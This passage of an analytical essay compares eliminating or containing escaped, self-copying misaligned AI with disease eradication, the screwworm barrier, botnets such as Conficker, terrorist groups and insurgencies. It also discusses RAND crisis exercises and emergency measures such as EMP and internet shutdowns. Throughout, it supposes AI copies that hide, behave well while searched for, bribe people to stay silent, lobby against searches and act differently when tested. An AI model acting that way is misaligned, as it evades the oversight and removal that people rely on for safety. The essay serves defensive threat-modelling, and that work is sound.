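Eight diseases are too few to show how much each condition matters. SARS shows that defenders can sometimes succeed without lasting protection. Measles meets every biological condition for eradication, so its return has to do with whether people keep up the effort, a condition the table leaves out.

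Misaligned AI copies would not always be visible. Victims of fraud complain, but a copy that has stopped stealing, or that earns its money honestly, attracts no more attention than a child who carries poliovirus without symptoms. About one polio infection in 200 causes paralysis, so Afghanistan's 42 cases suggest about 8,000 infections. Epidemiologists can make that estimate because biology keeps the ratio fairly stable. A misaligned AI could change the share of its copies that cause visible harm by behaving better whenever a search intensified, so a fall in damage would be weak evidence of a fall in numbers. Fraser's condition would also be hard to meet. If each copy produces four others, even removing copies at the first sign of trouble won't stop the spread if more than a quarter of the copying happens before that sign appears.

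Because few polio cases are visible, health workers also test sewage, which contains the virus even in places with no known patients, according to Khaama Press' *WHO Reports 4 New Polio Cases in Afghanistan* (2026). The equivalent for AI would be to look for traces in payments, electricity use and network traffic. It is unknown whether those traces are distinctive enough to identify a misaligned AI, and this may be the most important open question on this list.

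Misaligned AI could survive in hidden copies much as diseases survive in reservoirs, which is bad news for defenders. In 2014, staff clearing a storeroom at the US National Institutes of Health found vials of smallpox virus forgotten since the 1950s, and some of the virus was still alive. Viruses have also escaped from guarded stocks. A laboratory in Birmingham, England, was the source of a fatal smallpox infection in 1978, less than a year after the last natural case, and SARS infected laboratory workers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing within a year of the end of the 2003 outbreak. Model files are much easier to duplicate and hide than vials. Unlike a file or a vial, a dog infected with Guinea worm can contaminate ponds without any help. Enthusiasts who knowingly run a copy of a misaligned AI are more like the dog, so defenders should worry about them before they worry about forgotten disks.

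Patching software is only partly like immunizing people. A security patch closes one flaw on one computer, usually permanently, and a software company can send it to millions of machines in a day, which no vaccination team could match. But a patch does nothing about the next flaw, whereas smallpox vaccine protected people against every strain of smallpox. New software also brings new flaws, just as children are born without immunity. The filters used against Guinea worm work differently, by blocking the route the parasite needs without making anyone immune. Strict identity checks on rented computing might block a route that misaligned AI needs, provided nearly every provider applied them.

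AI can adapt faster than the diseases targeted for eradication, though nobody knows how much faster. The smallpox vaccine still worked after almost two centuries. A Guinea worm takes 10 to 14 months to complete its life cycle, so health workers have about a year to respond to each case. An AI agent can try a different approach within minutes. Changing its weights is slower and takes more computing, so the earliest escaped systems might change their tactics while their underlying ability hardly changes.

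Political support for eliminating misaligned AI might or might not last. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated against smallpox during the Cold War, partly because neither stood to gain from the disease, but some governments might see a use for a captured AI. On the other hand, Guinea worm and malaria mostly afflict poor people in poor countries, while misaligned AI would rob banks and companies in rich ones, so funding should continue for as long as the robberies do. After that, support could fade, as it did with rinderpest and measles.

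### The screwworm barrier

The New World screwworm is a fly whose maggots eat the living flesh of cattle, deer, pets and occasionally people. The fly remains common in South America, so of all the eradication campaigns, the one against it most resembles trying to keep one region free of misaligned AI that persists in another.

The method works because a female usually mates only once. Factories breed flies, sterilise them with radiation and release them, and a wild female that mates with a sterile male has no offspring. Edward Knipling, one of the American entomologists behind the idea, explained it with arithmetic. Suppose there are a million wild males and a million wild females, and that without intervention each generation is five times as large as the last. If nine million sterile males are released each generation, only one mating in ten is fertile at first, so the wild population halves.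 In the next generation, sterile males outnumber wild ones by 18 to one instead of nine to one, so the population falls faster. The number of wild females drops from a million to 500,000, then to about 132,000, 9,500, 50 and none.

Sterile flies therefore become more effective as the pest gets rarer, whereas searching takes more effort per find. But the flies eliminate the pest only if enough are released relative to the wild population. With three million sterile males instead of nine million, a quarter of matings are fertile, the wild population grows by 25% a generation, and the ratio of sterile to wild males falls each time. A factory that easily handles a small invasion therefore fails against one a few times larger.

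The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) declared the country free of self-sustaining screwworm populations in 1966. But flies kept crossing from Mexico, and in 1972 the south-western states had more than 90,000 infestations. The lasting solution was to eradicate the fly southward until the border left to defend was as short as possible. Mexico became free of the fly in 1991 and Panama in 2006. A joint US–Panamanian commission then dropped sterile flies over the Darién, the jungle on the Colombian border, for about $15 million a year. When the screwworm turned up in the Florida Keys in 2016, the factory in Panama was already producing sterile flies, and the USDA eliminated the outbreak in about six months.

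The barrier failed in 2023, when Panama found more than 6,500 cases, up from about 25 a year. The fly moved through Central America, probably with help from illegal cattle shipments, and reached southern Mexico in November 2024. KEDT's *New World screwworm cases climb to 53* (2026) dates the first US case of the outbreak to 3 June 2026.

Texas Public Radio's *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* (2026) says the USDA reported four new infestations in August and three in September, when the releases seemed to be working. Sonja Swiger, an entomologist at Texas A&M, thinks the heat was killing the flies. They came back when the weather cooled, with more than 90 infestations in November. By the end of that month they had spread across Texas, New Mexico and Arizona and were approaching California. KEDT's *New World screwworm cases rise to 130* (2026) records the first two cases in wild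 elk, which nobody inspects the way ranchers inspect cattle.

Factories in Panama and Mexico can make only about 200 million sterile flies a week, and the USDA wants 500 million, roughly what a single Mexican factory could produce before it closed in the early 2010s. Closing it made sense at the time because the short frontier in Panama needed far fewer flies. A new factory in Texas should open in April 2027. It will cost about $600 million, which would have paid for the barrier for forty years.

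Defenders against misaligned AI could easily repeat these mistakes. They might credit their own work for a lull that happened because the copies had run short of money or were waiting. They might also disband search teams that had found nothing for a decade, then find that the copies could spread faster than they could rebuild the teams. The comparison is weakest on geography, because the Darién is a narrow strip of land and the internet connects almost everything to everything. Large hosting firms and chip suppliers are the closest equivalent to that strip, but a copy that already has its own hardware doesn't have to go through them.

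### Containing or eliminating inside a patient

Doctors face the choice between containment and elimination when treating a single patient. Standard practice with cancer and many infections is to kill as many of the harmful cells as possible, which leaves fewer that could mutate into resistant ones. But if resistant cells already exist, this also kills the drug-sensitive cells that compete with them for space and nutrients, allowing the resistant cells to multiply freely.

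Hansen, Woods and Read (2017) analysed this trade-off mathematically in *How to Use a Chemotherapeutic Agent When Resistance to It Threatens the Patient*. In some situations, holding the cell population at a tolerable level more than doubled the time until treatment failed, even when resistance did not reduce the cells' fitness. In others, containment made a bad prognosis worse because the large surviving population kept producing new resistant cells. Containment is better than elimination when competition from drug-sensitive cells suppresses resistance more than their mutations add to it.

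*Integrating evolutionary dynamics into treatment of metastatic castrate-resistant prostate cancer* (Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues, 2017) describes a trial of containment in eleven men with advanced prostate cancer. Each man took the drug abiraterone until his level of PSA, a blood protein that roughly tracks tumour size, had fallen by half. He then stopped until it returned to its starting level, and repeated the cycle. Ten of the eleven kept cycling stably. The median time until the cancer progressed was at least 27 months, compared with about 16.5 months under standard continuous dosing, and the men used about half as much drug. In a 2022 follow-up with 17 men on this on-and-off schedule and 16 receiving standard care, the medians were 33.5 and 14.3 months.

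These are striking differences, but the groups were tiny and the researchers didn't assign patients to them at random. Men who join an experimental trial may be healthier or get closer attention than those who don't. The trial also admitted only men who had responded well to the drug at first, so comparing its results with other published ones is risky. Researchers in Australia and the Netherlands have since set up a randomised trial, which is the right way to test whether the treatment made the difference. The cancer was also incurable, so the trial compared two ways of delaying failure, and the men weren't giving up a chance of elimination.

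For AI, the equivalent of resistant cells would be stealthy copies, which defenders rarely detect. Whether tolerating easily detected copies would hold back the stealthy ones depends on what the two kinds compete for. In the small population model used earlier, there is room for 10,000 copies, and each produces 0.20 new ones a day. Suppose defenders catch only 5% of the stealthy copies a day. If they tolerate 5,000 easily detected copies, which take up half the room, ten stealthy copies need about three months to become a thousand. If they remove all the easily detected copies, the stealthy ones need only about one month.

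With room for a million copies, however, those 5,000 would barely slow the stealthy ones. The 5,000 would meanwhile keep doing damage, and each would be another chance for a stealthier variant to appear. A misaligned AI could probably use far more computers than the number of copies governments would tolerate, so the medical case for containment applies poorly to AI. Where hardware is scarce, defenders can let aligned systems and ordinary customers use it up, an option doctors don't have.

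### What no pathogen does

Disease campaigns have met plenty of human opposition, such as the Taliban's vaccination ban, which helps polio spread, but the pathogens had no part in organising it. A misaligned AI could campaign for a similar ban on searching for it, hire lawyers for the owners of the computers it runs on, or persuade them that the searchers are the real threat. The Guinea worm programme pays people $100 or more to report a case. If a similar reward were offered for reporting an AI, the AI could use stolen money to pay people more to keep quiet.

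Pathogens don't study the people fighting them, so smallpox teams could publish their methods, train thousands of volunteers openly and use the same routine in every village. If a search for copies of a misaligned AI were that open, the copies would learn how to avoid it. Secrecy, however, would make it harder for countries to cooperate or to check one another's claims of success. Pathogens also can't bargain, whereas a misaligned AI might pause its activity as an offer to negotiate.

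The defenders' most important advantage over disease and pest campaigns is that they can use AI systems much like the misaligned one. Those campaigns have only faint equivalents, such as sterile flies and the oral polio vaccine, which contains live, weakened poliovirus. The weakened virus spreads from child to child, protecting some whom the vaccinators missed, but very occasionally it regains the ability to paralyse. In 2016 the polio campaign removed the type 2 component from the vaccine to end that risk, since wild type 2 virus was already extinct. But weakened type 2 virus was still circulating in some places, fewer and fewer children were immune to it, and the outbreaks that followed paralysed more than 3,000 children.

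## The record against malware, insurgents and terrorist groups

People who write a computer worm can read about the campaign against them and change the worm in response. Insurgents and terrorists can likewise change their tactics. In this respect they all resemble misaligned AI more closely than any pathogen does, although in each case people do the planning.

### Conficker after its authors left

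The Conficker worm began spreading in November 2008 through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft had released a patch, but by January a third of machines still lacked it. The infected computers formed a botnet, a network of machines that carry out commands from whoever controls it. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, followed these computers over the next six years.

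Every day the infected machines checked a list of web addresses for instructions. A working group of technology companies, researchers and internet registries tried to block the whole list, because the worm's authors needed only one address to regain control. The group mostly succeeded, but it made small errors twice in March 2009. The worm's authors used these errors to install a new version, which had a daily list two hundred times as long, on some of the machines. In April they used those machines to sell fake antivirus software, which close to a million people bought. They later abandoned the botnet, leaving millions of infected computers that nobody was directing.

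The working group had put its own servers at many of the addresses the worm contacted for instructions, so the servers recorded the machines that connected. Asghari and colleagues used these records, which run from February 2009 to September 2014. The records identified machines only by internet address, which made them hard to count. A home connection in Germany typically got a new address every 24 hours, so one infected computer there could look like seven in a week, while a connection in the Netherlands could keep the same address for months. The researchers therefore counted different addresses per hour. This misses computers that are switched off, but it can still give the right rate of decline if the missing share stays about the same.

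In most of the 62 countries compared, infections peaked around the end of 2010 and then fell by a roughly constant percentage each week. The median rate of decline was 0.009 a week, or 1 − e^(−0.009 × 52) = 37% a year. The decline was about 23% a year in the slowest countries and more than 50% in the fastest. Six years after the outbreak, nearly a million machines still had the worm. At 37% a year, the number would take about another 22 years to fall from a million to forty.

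Much of the decline may have come from people replacing old computers rather than from clean-up. In many countries the botnet shrank more slowly than the market share of Windows XP and Vista, the main versions the worm could infect, so people with infected computers seem to have replaced them more slowly than average.

Several governments and industry groups had set up national centres to speed up the clean-up. The centres gave internet providers lists of infected customers and offered removal tools and advice. Asghari and colleagues found that the centres had no visible effect on how fast the worm spread, how many computers it reached or how quickly it declined. Infections declined at similar rates in countries with and without a centre, and chance alone would produce a difference at least as large about half the time (p = 0.54).

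Only a handful of countries had centres, so the comparison could have missed a modest effect. Germany's centre opened after much of the response to Conficker had taken place. Internet providers may have decided that acting against a worm that no one controlled wasn't worth the expense. Two North American providers that did warn their customers said some ignored repeated notices and others caught the worm again soon after removing it.

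Routine software maintenance seems to have mattered more. Other things being equal, countries where unlicensed software was common had about 5.5 times as many infections per vulnerable user at the peak as countries where it was rare. People with pirated copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates, which would have protected them without any effort.

Conficker remained on a million machines but, like the tetanus bacterium in the earlier example, did almost no damage of its own. Its presence was still a warning sign of other infections. About 15% of the internet addresses with GameOver Zeus, a more dangerous botnet, also appeared in the Conficker records over the same six weeks. A day-by-day comparison, which is less affected by computers changing addresses, gave 6%. Either figure is high for two infections that each affected a small fraction of internet users, and it suggests that the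 same neglected computers kept getting infected.

The working group made Conficker nearly harmless by cutting it off from the people who controlled it. Defenders couldn't do this to an AI that makes its own decisions, though they could come close if the AI had to rent its model from a company. Conficker used so little computing power that computer owners could overlook it for years, whereas a large AI model might need more than a hundred expensive chips. The worm is therefore a better guide to forgotten files and small agents than to running copies of a leading model.

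### Emotet and Mirai

The operators of Emotet, a botnet that first appeared in 2014, sold other criminals access to infected computers. In January 2021 police from eight countries seized its servers and used them to send the infected machines an update set to remove the malware that April. The update cleaned even machines whose owners did nothing, which the Conficker centres never managed. But the police hadn't caught everyone behind Emotet, and by November it was back, with help from another criminal botnet. It sent spam on and off until the spring of 2023, then largely disappeared.

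The police had dealt with the infected computers, but Emotet could return because a small number of people still had the code, the skill and the right criminal contacts. A misaligned AI might similarly return from one copy that the defenders missed, and it could probably rebuild faster than a criminal gang. Emotet also survived partly because another group found it useful. A defender who had removed every known copy of an AI would need to consider who else might want it back, including criminals and governments.

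Mirai's creators lost control of it in a different way, when one of them published its code in September 2016. That year the malware infected hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and video recorders, which its operators used to overwhelm websites with traffic. Three weeks after the code's release, attackers used it against Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, and much of the United States lost access to services such as Twitter and Netflix for several hours.

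In 2017, three Americans pleaded guilty to creating the Mirai malware, but by then anybody could modify the code. In 2025, a botnet called Aisuru, built partly on that code, carried out some of the largest traffic attacks ever recorded. Mirai and its modified descendants have lasted about a decade, mostly after its creators had stopped. Restarting an infected device usually removed Mirai, but the device could catch it again within minutes because the weakness that let it in was still there. Defenders could therefore have removed it from every device in a city without lowering the number of infections for long.

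Publishing an AI model's weights would be much like publishing Mirai's code. The main difference is that Mirai could run on a cheap camera, so it had an enormous and growing supply of possible hosts. If a misaligned AI needs scarce hardware, many people could download its published weights but far fewer could run them. This limit would weaken as chips improved and developers got the same performance from smaller models.

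### Damage that societies tolerate

No government has eliminated cybercrime, and none seriously expects to. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about 860,000 complaints in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. Those losses are less than 0.1% of American economic output, and people still bank and shop online. The losses are spread across many victims, and much stricter controls would inconvenience everyone else.

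This is a form of containment, but the amount of damage people tolerate isn't fixed. Reported losses were about $4.2 billion in 2020, so they roughly quadrupled in four years without the public ever deciding that they had become intolerable. A society might accept growing damage from misaligned AI in the same way, especially if each year's increase were small enough to get used to.

The FBI figure is the total of the losses that victims report through an online form. Many victims never report, because they are embarrassed, think it is pointless or don't know that anyone has robbed them. When the FBI secretly gained access to the systems of Hive, a gang that locked companies' files and demanded payment, it found that only about a fifth of the victims had reported the crime. In England and Wales, the Office for National Statistics estimates from household surveys that victims report fewer than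 one in seven frauds. Multiplying the FBI figure by five or seven would still be wrong, because people are probably more likely to report a large loss than a small one.

The FBI's figure for losses from ransomware, the kind of crime Hive committed, also excludes lost business, wages and repairs unless victims include them in their complaints. The FBI's total for all reported losses includes crimes that have little to do with malware. Investment scams, which depend mostly on persuasion, accounted for more than a third of it.

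Surveys catch unreported crimes, but a few answers can dominate the result. If researchers question 2,000 people in a country of 260 million adults, each respondent represents 130,000 adults. One respondent who claims to have lost $100,000 adds $13 billion to the national estimate. If that person misremembered, or if nobody else in the country lost a similar amount, the estimate is badly wrong.

With records like these, officials could find it hard to tell whether misaligned AI was staying below an agreed ceiling. If forty copies each stole $1 million a year, American losses would rise by about a quarter of 1%, far less than the normal yearly change. Most victims would also not know whether a person or an AI had deceived them. A ceiling on damage would be of little use without a way to attribute crimes to particular AI systems.

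### How terrorist groups end

Unlike malware, armed groups have members who can quit, inform or make peace. In *How Terrorist Groups End*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Jones and Libicki (2008) examined 648 groups that existed at some time between 1968 and 2006. They dated each group's end from the earliest evidence that it had disappeared or stopped using terrorism, then judged what had contributed most to that end. They categorised splintered groups separately because the members continued to use terrorism under another name.

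| Position by 2006 | Groups | Share of the 268 full endings | Share of all 648 | Nearest outcome for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turned to politics or non-violence | 114 | 43% | 18% | Negotiated coexistence |
| Ended by policing | 107 | 40% | 17% | Elimination of a lineage |
| Achieved its goals | 27 | 10% | 4% | Takeover, if that was the goal |
| Ended by military force | 20 | 7% | 3% | Elimination of a lineage |
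| Splintered | 136 | Not counted | 21% | Modified descendants carry on |
| Still active | 244 | Not counted | 38% | Containment or growth |

Police and soldiers together account for 47% of the full endings, but those cases make up only 20% of all the groups. The lower figure is the better starting point for estimating how often governments have forcibly eliminated a terrorist group. It would probably have risen had the study continued after 2006, since some of the active groups had only recently formed.

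The 43% for politics includes groups that signed peace agreements, such as the Irish Republican Army (IRA) and El Salvador's FMLN, but also small protest groups that committed a few attacks and then went back to peaceful activism. One had bombed a car dealership in Germany over the imprisonment of an American journalist. Such cases don't show that governments can negotiate with a determined enemy. Jones and Libicki did find that groups with narrow goals, such as changing one policy, were more likely to end through politics than those that wanted to remake society. A misaligned AI that wanted only enough computing power to keep running might likewise be easier to bargain with than one with unlimited ambitions, if the defenders could tell which they were facing.

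Outcomes varied greatly with a group's size. Policing was quite effective against groups with fewer than 1,000 members but almost never ended larger ones. Groups with more than 10,000 members achieved their goals more than a quarter of the time, while those with fewer than 1,000 rarely did. Part of this pattern may be reverse causation, because winning groups attract recruits, but it still supports acting against an opponent before it grows.

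Religious groups came closer to permanent containment than any other type. Only 32% of them had ended by 2006, compared with 62% of all groups, and not simply because they were newer. None of the 45 that had ended did so by achieving its goals, so a group can be very hard to eliminate and still have little chance of winning.

### The groups that nobody recorded

The RAND database relies on news reports, and before 1998 it covered only international attacks. A small group that police broke up before it did anything newsworthy may be missing from the data. Jones and Libicki suspect that reporters were more likely to notice small groups in rich countries with many news outlets.

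Missing groups could change the results considerably. If police had quietly broken up another 300 groups, policing would account for 407 of 568 full endings, or 72% instead of 40%. But other unrecorded groups may have given up because of boredom or quarrels, and counting them would lower policing's share. The database probably overstates how long a typical group lasts, because a group that survives longer has more chances to get into the news.

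Records of misaligned AI could have the same flaw. A company that stops an escape within minutes might tell nobody, while an escape that lasts for months would probably become public. If researchers counted only the public cases, they would underestimate how often early action works.

### Insurgents with somewhere to go

One participant in the debate over self-replicating AI argued that governments rarely eliminate insurgent groups. RAND's *How Insurgencies End* (Connable and Libicki, 2010) compared 89 insurgencies, of which governments had won 28, insurgents had won 26, 19 had mixed results and 16 were ongoing. This suggests that governments win about half of the insurgencies that have a clear winner, although victory doesn't always remove every fighter. Peru's Shining Path re-emerged after its defeat, and the Real IRA, a splinter group, rejected the 1998 peace agreement in Northern Ireland.

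Insurgencies are conflicts that early suppression has already failed to stop, so the nearly even record against them is no guide to how a newly escaped AI would fare. Jones and Libicki, for example, count a conflict as an insurgency only if more than 1,000 people have died in it, while nearly two thirds of the terrorist groups in their data had fewer than 100 members. Insurgencies are better compared to a misaligned AI that has already grown large enough to fight openly.

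Insurgents won more often when they had sanctuary, meaning a place to rest, train and organise out of the government's reach. Of the 26 insurgencies that won, 23 had it. It is harder to say how much sanctuary improves the odds. Connable and Libicki report 23 victories out of 52 insurgencies with sanctuary and three out of 22 without, but that makes 74 cases, and only 54 of their insurgencies had a clear winner. They also found that sanctuary helped only when the host provided it willingly. Insurgents who sheltered in a country too weak to expel them did no better than average.

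If the same holds for AI, a misaligned copy protected by a government would be more dangerous than a hidden one. A copy on a forgotten server has a place to run, but a government that wanted to use the AI could also give it chips, electricity and legal protection.

Foreign state support showed a similar pattern. Among insurgencies with a clear winner, those with a state sponsor won about two thirds of the time. When the sponsor withdrew completely, insurgents won only about a fifth of the time. Withdrawal may have caused some of those defeats, but sponsors also tend to abandon a side that is already losing. The analysts who rated each insurgency knew how most of them had turned out, which could have influenced their ratings of factors such as popularity and competence.

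The median insurgency lasted ten years, and when governments won, the insurgency tended to fade away slowly. Governments did slightly better in longer wars, which counts against the common belief that insurgents win just by surviving. Sri Lanka fought the Tamil Tigers, who wanted a separate state, from 1983 to 2009. In 2002 the government let the Tigers run part of the north, but in 2009 the army destroyed them in an offensive that also killed many thousands of civilians.

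Just after the Tigers' defeat, Connable and Libicki expected that long negotiations would most likely follow, with amnesties and at least one violent splinter group or set of dormant cells. They warned that the war might start again, but no insurgency has resumed in the 17 years since. A pattern across 89 wars can still be a poor guide to the next one, and Connable and Libicki caution against using it as a prediction. The Tigers' defeat also shows that governments can sometimes eliminate a large and capable opponent after decades of failure, though doing so caused harm that most people would not accept in order to remove a few dozen fraudulent AI copies.

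### From people to copies

Many armed groups end because their members want a different life. Hans-Joachim Klein, a West German who helped take oil ministers hostage in Vienna in 1975, later left the underground partly because he was tired of living in hiding. Italy offered terrorists shorter sentences in return for information, and 389 had accepted by 1989. Copies of an AI would lack two of the reasons people have for leaving such groups, because they have no families to return to and wouldn't fear prison.

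The RAND data allow a rough check on how much this matters. If the 114 groups that turned to politics were instead still active, and splintered groups also count as survivors, 76% of the 648 groups would have continued in some form, governments would have forcibly ended 20%, and 4% would have achieved their goals. These assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, since governments would probably have defeated some of the 114 eventually. They also make containment look far more common than victory by either side.

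Peace might still be possible with some AI systems, but it would probably work differently than with human groups. A group of 500 people loses members one at a time as they get tired, frightened or disillusioned. Identical copies of an AI would tend to react the same way to the same offer, so an offer might persuade nearly all of them or none. Modified descendants would be less uniform and might even compete with one another, as terrorist groups do for money and recruits. Defenders could take advantage of that competition.

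Lack of human support could be a misaligned AI's biggest weakness, because few people would knowingly support an AI that was robbing them. Insurgents depend on civilians for food, shelter, recruits and silence, and Connable and Libicki found that civilians' willingness to report them usually reflected how well the government's campaign was going. Mao Zedong thought an insurgency became almost impossible to destroy once 15% to 25% of the population supported it.

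But an AI doesn't need many supporters, because it can copy itself instead of recruiting and can pay for what it needs. If one internet user in a million were willing to host it, about 6,000 people worldwide would be, and perhaps forty of them would own suitable hardware. The AI could also deceive people who would never help it knowingly. Winning over the general public would therefore help defenders less than it helps a government fighting insurgents, and finding the few people willing to help the AI would help them more.

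Connable and Libicki found that insurgencies with a unified hierarchy did better than fragmented networks. Leaders make a group more effective, but they also make it more vulnerable to arrests. Copies of an AI might avoid this trade-off, because they could share the same aims and pursue similar plans without a leader. They would still have to communicate to divide up work or respond to something unexpected, and each message would give defenders another chance to find them.

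Acting while a group is small probably matters for AI too, but defenders would have less time. Terrorist groups usually take years to recruit a thousand members. In the population model used earlier, if each copy produces 0.20 new copies a day and defenders remove 10% of all copies daily, ten copies become a thousand in about seven weeks. The threshold of 1,000 members has no special meaning for AI, since a thousand copies could do far more work than a thousand people, or far less if they were short of computing power.

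If defenders capture a working copy of an AI, they can run it thousands of times in a sealed system to see how it responds to different offers, threats and searches. Police have no such advantage with an arrested terrorist, who can refuse to talk or give information that is wrong or out of date. The copy might behave differently if it worked out that it was being tested, and descendants that had changed since the capture might not respond as it did. Even so, the defenders could rehearse against something very close to their real opponent, which neither the Conficker working group nor the Sri Lankan army could do.

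## Crisis exercises and studies of emergency responses

Some American officials have already rehearsed fighting rogue AI, using a scripted scenario rather than a captured copy of such an AI. Researchers have also studied what governments could do in such an emergency and how much harm those responses would cause.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency, which four groups played, starting in spring 2025. Each group took the roles of the senior officials who advise the US president in a security crisis, and had two hours to agree on recommendations. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. One group was all officials, and another was mostly junior analysts.

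In the first turn, a major cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and have begun taking over factories. They don't communicate, and their goals are unknown.

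The participants' recommendations depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help in locking down networks quickly. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while cooperating closely with it, so a wrong guess in the first week might leave the defenders without an ally they needed the following week.

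Waiting for certainty is also risky, because in the population model used earlier, the number of copies roughly quadruples in a week if nobody removes them. The participants therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

After the disclosure, every group wanted to attack the agents but was unsure how. Suggestions ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Every group also wanted to shut down machines that the agents might exploit, but didn't know which were most at risk. The government would need help from the companies that make and run those machines, some of them abroad. In two groups, some participants thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would destroy equipment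 needed to end the crisis.

Many participants thought that current capabilities were insufficient and that an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible. They wanted a plan prepared in advance, back-up systems for essential services, a private channel to Beijing and a way to analyse AI models quickly. Some also saw value in capturing copies of the rogue AI to study.

### What a scripted opponent can show

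The judgement that a response might be nearly impossible partly reflects the script, in which the agents had already spread worldwide by the second turn. Better decisions in the first turn couldn't have prevented this, because RAND had written both turns beforehand. The four groups' agreement adds little support for the judgement, since they all faced nearly the same scenario. If the script had made the agents run short of computing power after a week, the participants would probably have felt more confident.

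The exercise is better evidence about the defenders, because it shows what experienced people ask for in a crisis, where they disagree and which tools they wish they had. Smith and colleagues claim little more than this. They describe games as a way to explore problems whose important factors nobody fully understands yet. In later runs, they may let participants identify the attacker quickly. Comparing those runs with the first four could show whether better attribution changes decisions, but not whether the decisions would work.

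The story also stops early in the contest. Whether defenders eliminate a misaligned AI or only contain it depends largely on what they do months or years later, when few copies remain and the restrictions have become unpopular. An exercise about that period might start with forty known copies, an impatient public and a search budget due for renewal. A team of people or an AI system could play the misaligned AI and respond to the defenders' moves. The organisers would still have to decide how much computing power and money to give it.

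Other drills could test equipment instead of judgement. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* (2026), an opinion piece on military AI, describes a hypothetical logistics system whose main screen confirms a stop order while a second agent keeps redirecting shipments. It proposes that defence programmes prove, under stress, that operators can withdraw an AI's authority everywhere and continue essential work without it. Such a drill has a clear pass or fail result, but it covers only systems that the operators control, so it would help little with copies on other people's computers.

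### Three measures with global reach

Michael Vermeer, one of the RAND researchers behind the exercise, told Vox that "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" when they discuss such crises. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three measures that the United States could conceivably take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. Vermeer assumes an AI far more dangerous than forty fraudulent copies, one that has spread around the world or is about to, and that threatens an imminent catastrophe.

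The most drastic measure is to explode nuclear weapons in space, which would produce electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics on the ground. Each explosion strongly affects a fairly small area, so covering even a tenth of the world's land could take well over a hundred explosions. Buildings weaken the pulse, and large computing centres may be particularly well shielded. Nobody can know how much damage the pulses would do without trying them.

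Electricity networks might well fail, which would disrupt the AI but also cut power to homes and hospitals. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. If the AI then restored itself from back-ups, people would have to fight it without the computers, communications and electricity they had just destroyed. Vermeer doubts the measure is viable. When defenders know where the AI is running, they could cut the power to those sites and do much less harm.

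Shutting down the internet would be difficult because many organisations in many countries run it and traffic can take alternative routes. The US government probably couldn't do it alone. A capable AI might keep communicating over whatever connections remained, while payments, emergency services and industrial systems failed. Even a successful shutdown would only stop the AI from spreading and coordinating. Defenders would still have to find and remove the existing copies, and organise that work without the internet.

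Vermeer's third option is specialised AI, which he thinks is the most likely of the three to work, though still highly speculative. He describes "digital vermin" that would copy themselves onto computers and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs, and a "hunter/killer AI" that would search for the rogue AI's copies and delete them.

Vermin might help in the population model. Suppose each copy of the rogue AI normally produces 0.20 new copies a day and defenders remove 10% of existing copies a day. If vermin took up 60% of the available computing capacity, each copy would produce at most 0.08 new ones a day, so R would fall from 2 to 0.8 and the population would die out. But the vermin would also take that capacity from the computers' owners. They would have to survive the rogue AI's attempts to delete them, so Vermeer wants them to be able to modify themselves. The defenders would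 then have released a self-copying, adaptable program much like the rogue AI. A built-in off switch would make the vermin easier to remove later, but the rogue AI might find and use it first.

A hunter/killer AI would need to beat the rogue AI while remaining under human control. Vermeer suspects that these requirements may conflict, since restrictions that keep the hunter under control could also make it lose. The hunter would have an important advantage, because defenders could give it entire data centres to run on, while the rogue AI might have to scavenge computing power from scattered machines.

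The order of these measures could also matter. Vermeer suggests starting with AI tools, then restricting the internet to slow further spread, and using the nuclear option only as a last resort. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, would restrict networks and computing first, because AI tools can't immediately cut off what the rogue AI needs to run. Starting with AI tools gives the rogue AI's copies time to spread, but the tools may be unable to reach those copies if the network is cut first.

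Defenders might reduce both problems by dividing the network into sections and clearing one at a time, much as felling one group of infected trees at a time worked in the plant-disease simulations. This would work only if they could stop copies from returning to cleared sections.

### Weighing the harm of a response

The measures most likely to reach every copy of an AI could do much more harm than a contained AI, because they affect every computer, whether or not it has a copy. Suppose forty copies each steal $1 million a year, and an internet shutdown would do $10 billion of damage. The shutdown would cost as much as 250 years of theft, and the copies might still be there afterwards.

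The comparison changes if the copies might cause a disaster. A 1% chance of $1 trillion in damage is an expected loss of $10 billion, which matches the cost of the shutdown. But that loss would justify the shutdown only if the shutdown removed the entire risk, and Vermeer expects copies to remain afterward.

Gruetzemacher proposes that governments use a drastic measure only when the damage from an incident is roughly as great as the damage the measure would do. He sorts responses into three classes. The mildest includes local steps, such as disabling a single data centre. The second includes restrictions on important infrastructure, such as networks or groups of data centres. The most severe is an emergency shutdown of power or production, which could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people.

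His rule would stop governments from wrecking the economy to remove a few thieves, but it could also make them act too late. If the rule counts only damage already done, and an AI's damage doubles every month, a government that waits for the total to rise from $1 billion to $10 billion loses more than three months. Expected future damage would be a better test, but it is much harder to estimate. Like the legal limits on defensive AI, the rule also permits only milder measures when fewer copies are active, even if finding the last ones requires more drastic measures.

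### Extremely costly or impossible to reverse

Gruetzemacher also distinguishes loss of control that is "extremely costly" to reverse from loss that is "impossible" to reverse. In the first case, people can still regain control and need a plan to do so. In his two-step response, defenders first stop the AI from operating freely by restricting the computers, networks, robots, factories or electricity it depends on. They then remove the threat before lifting the restrictions.

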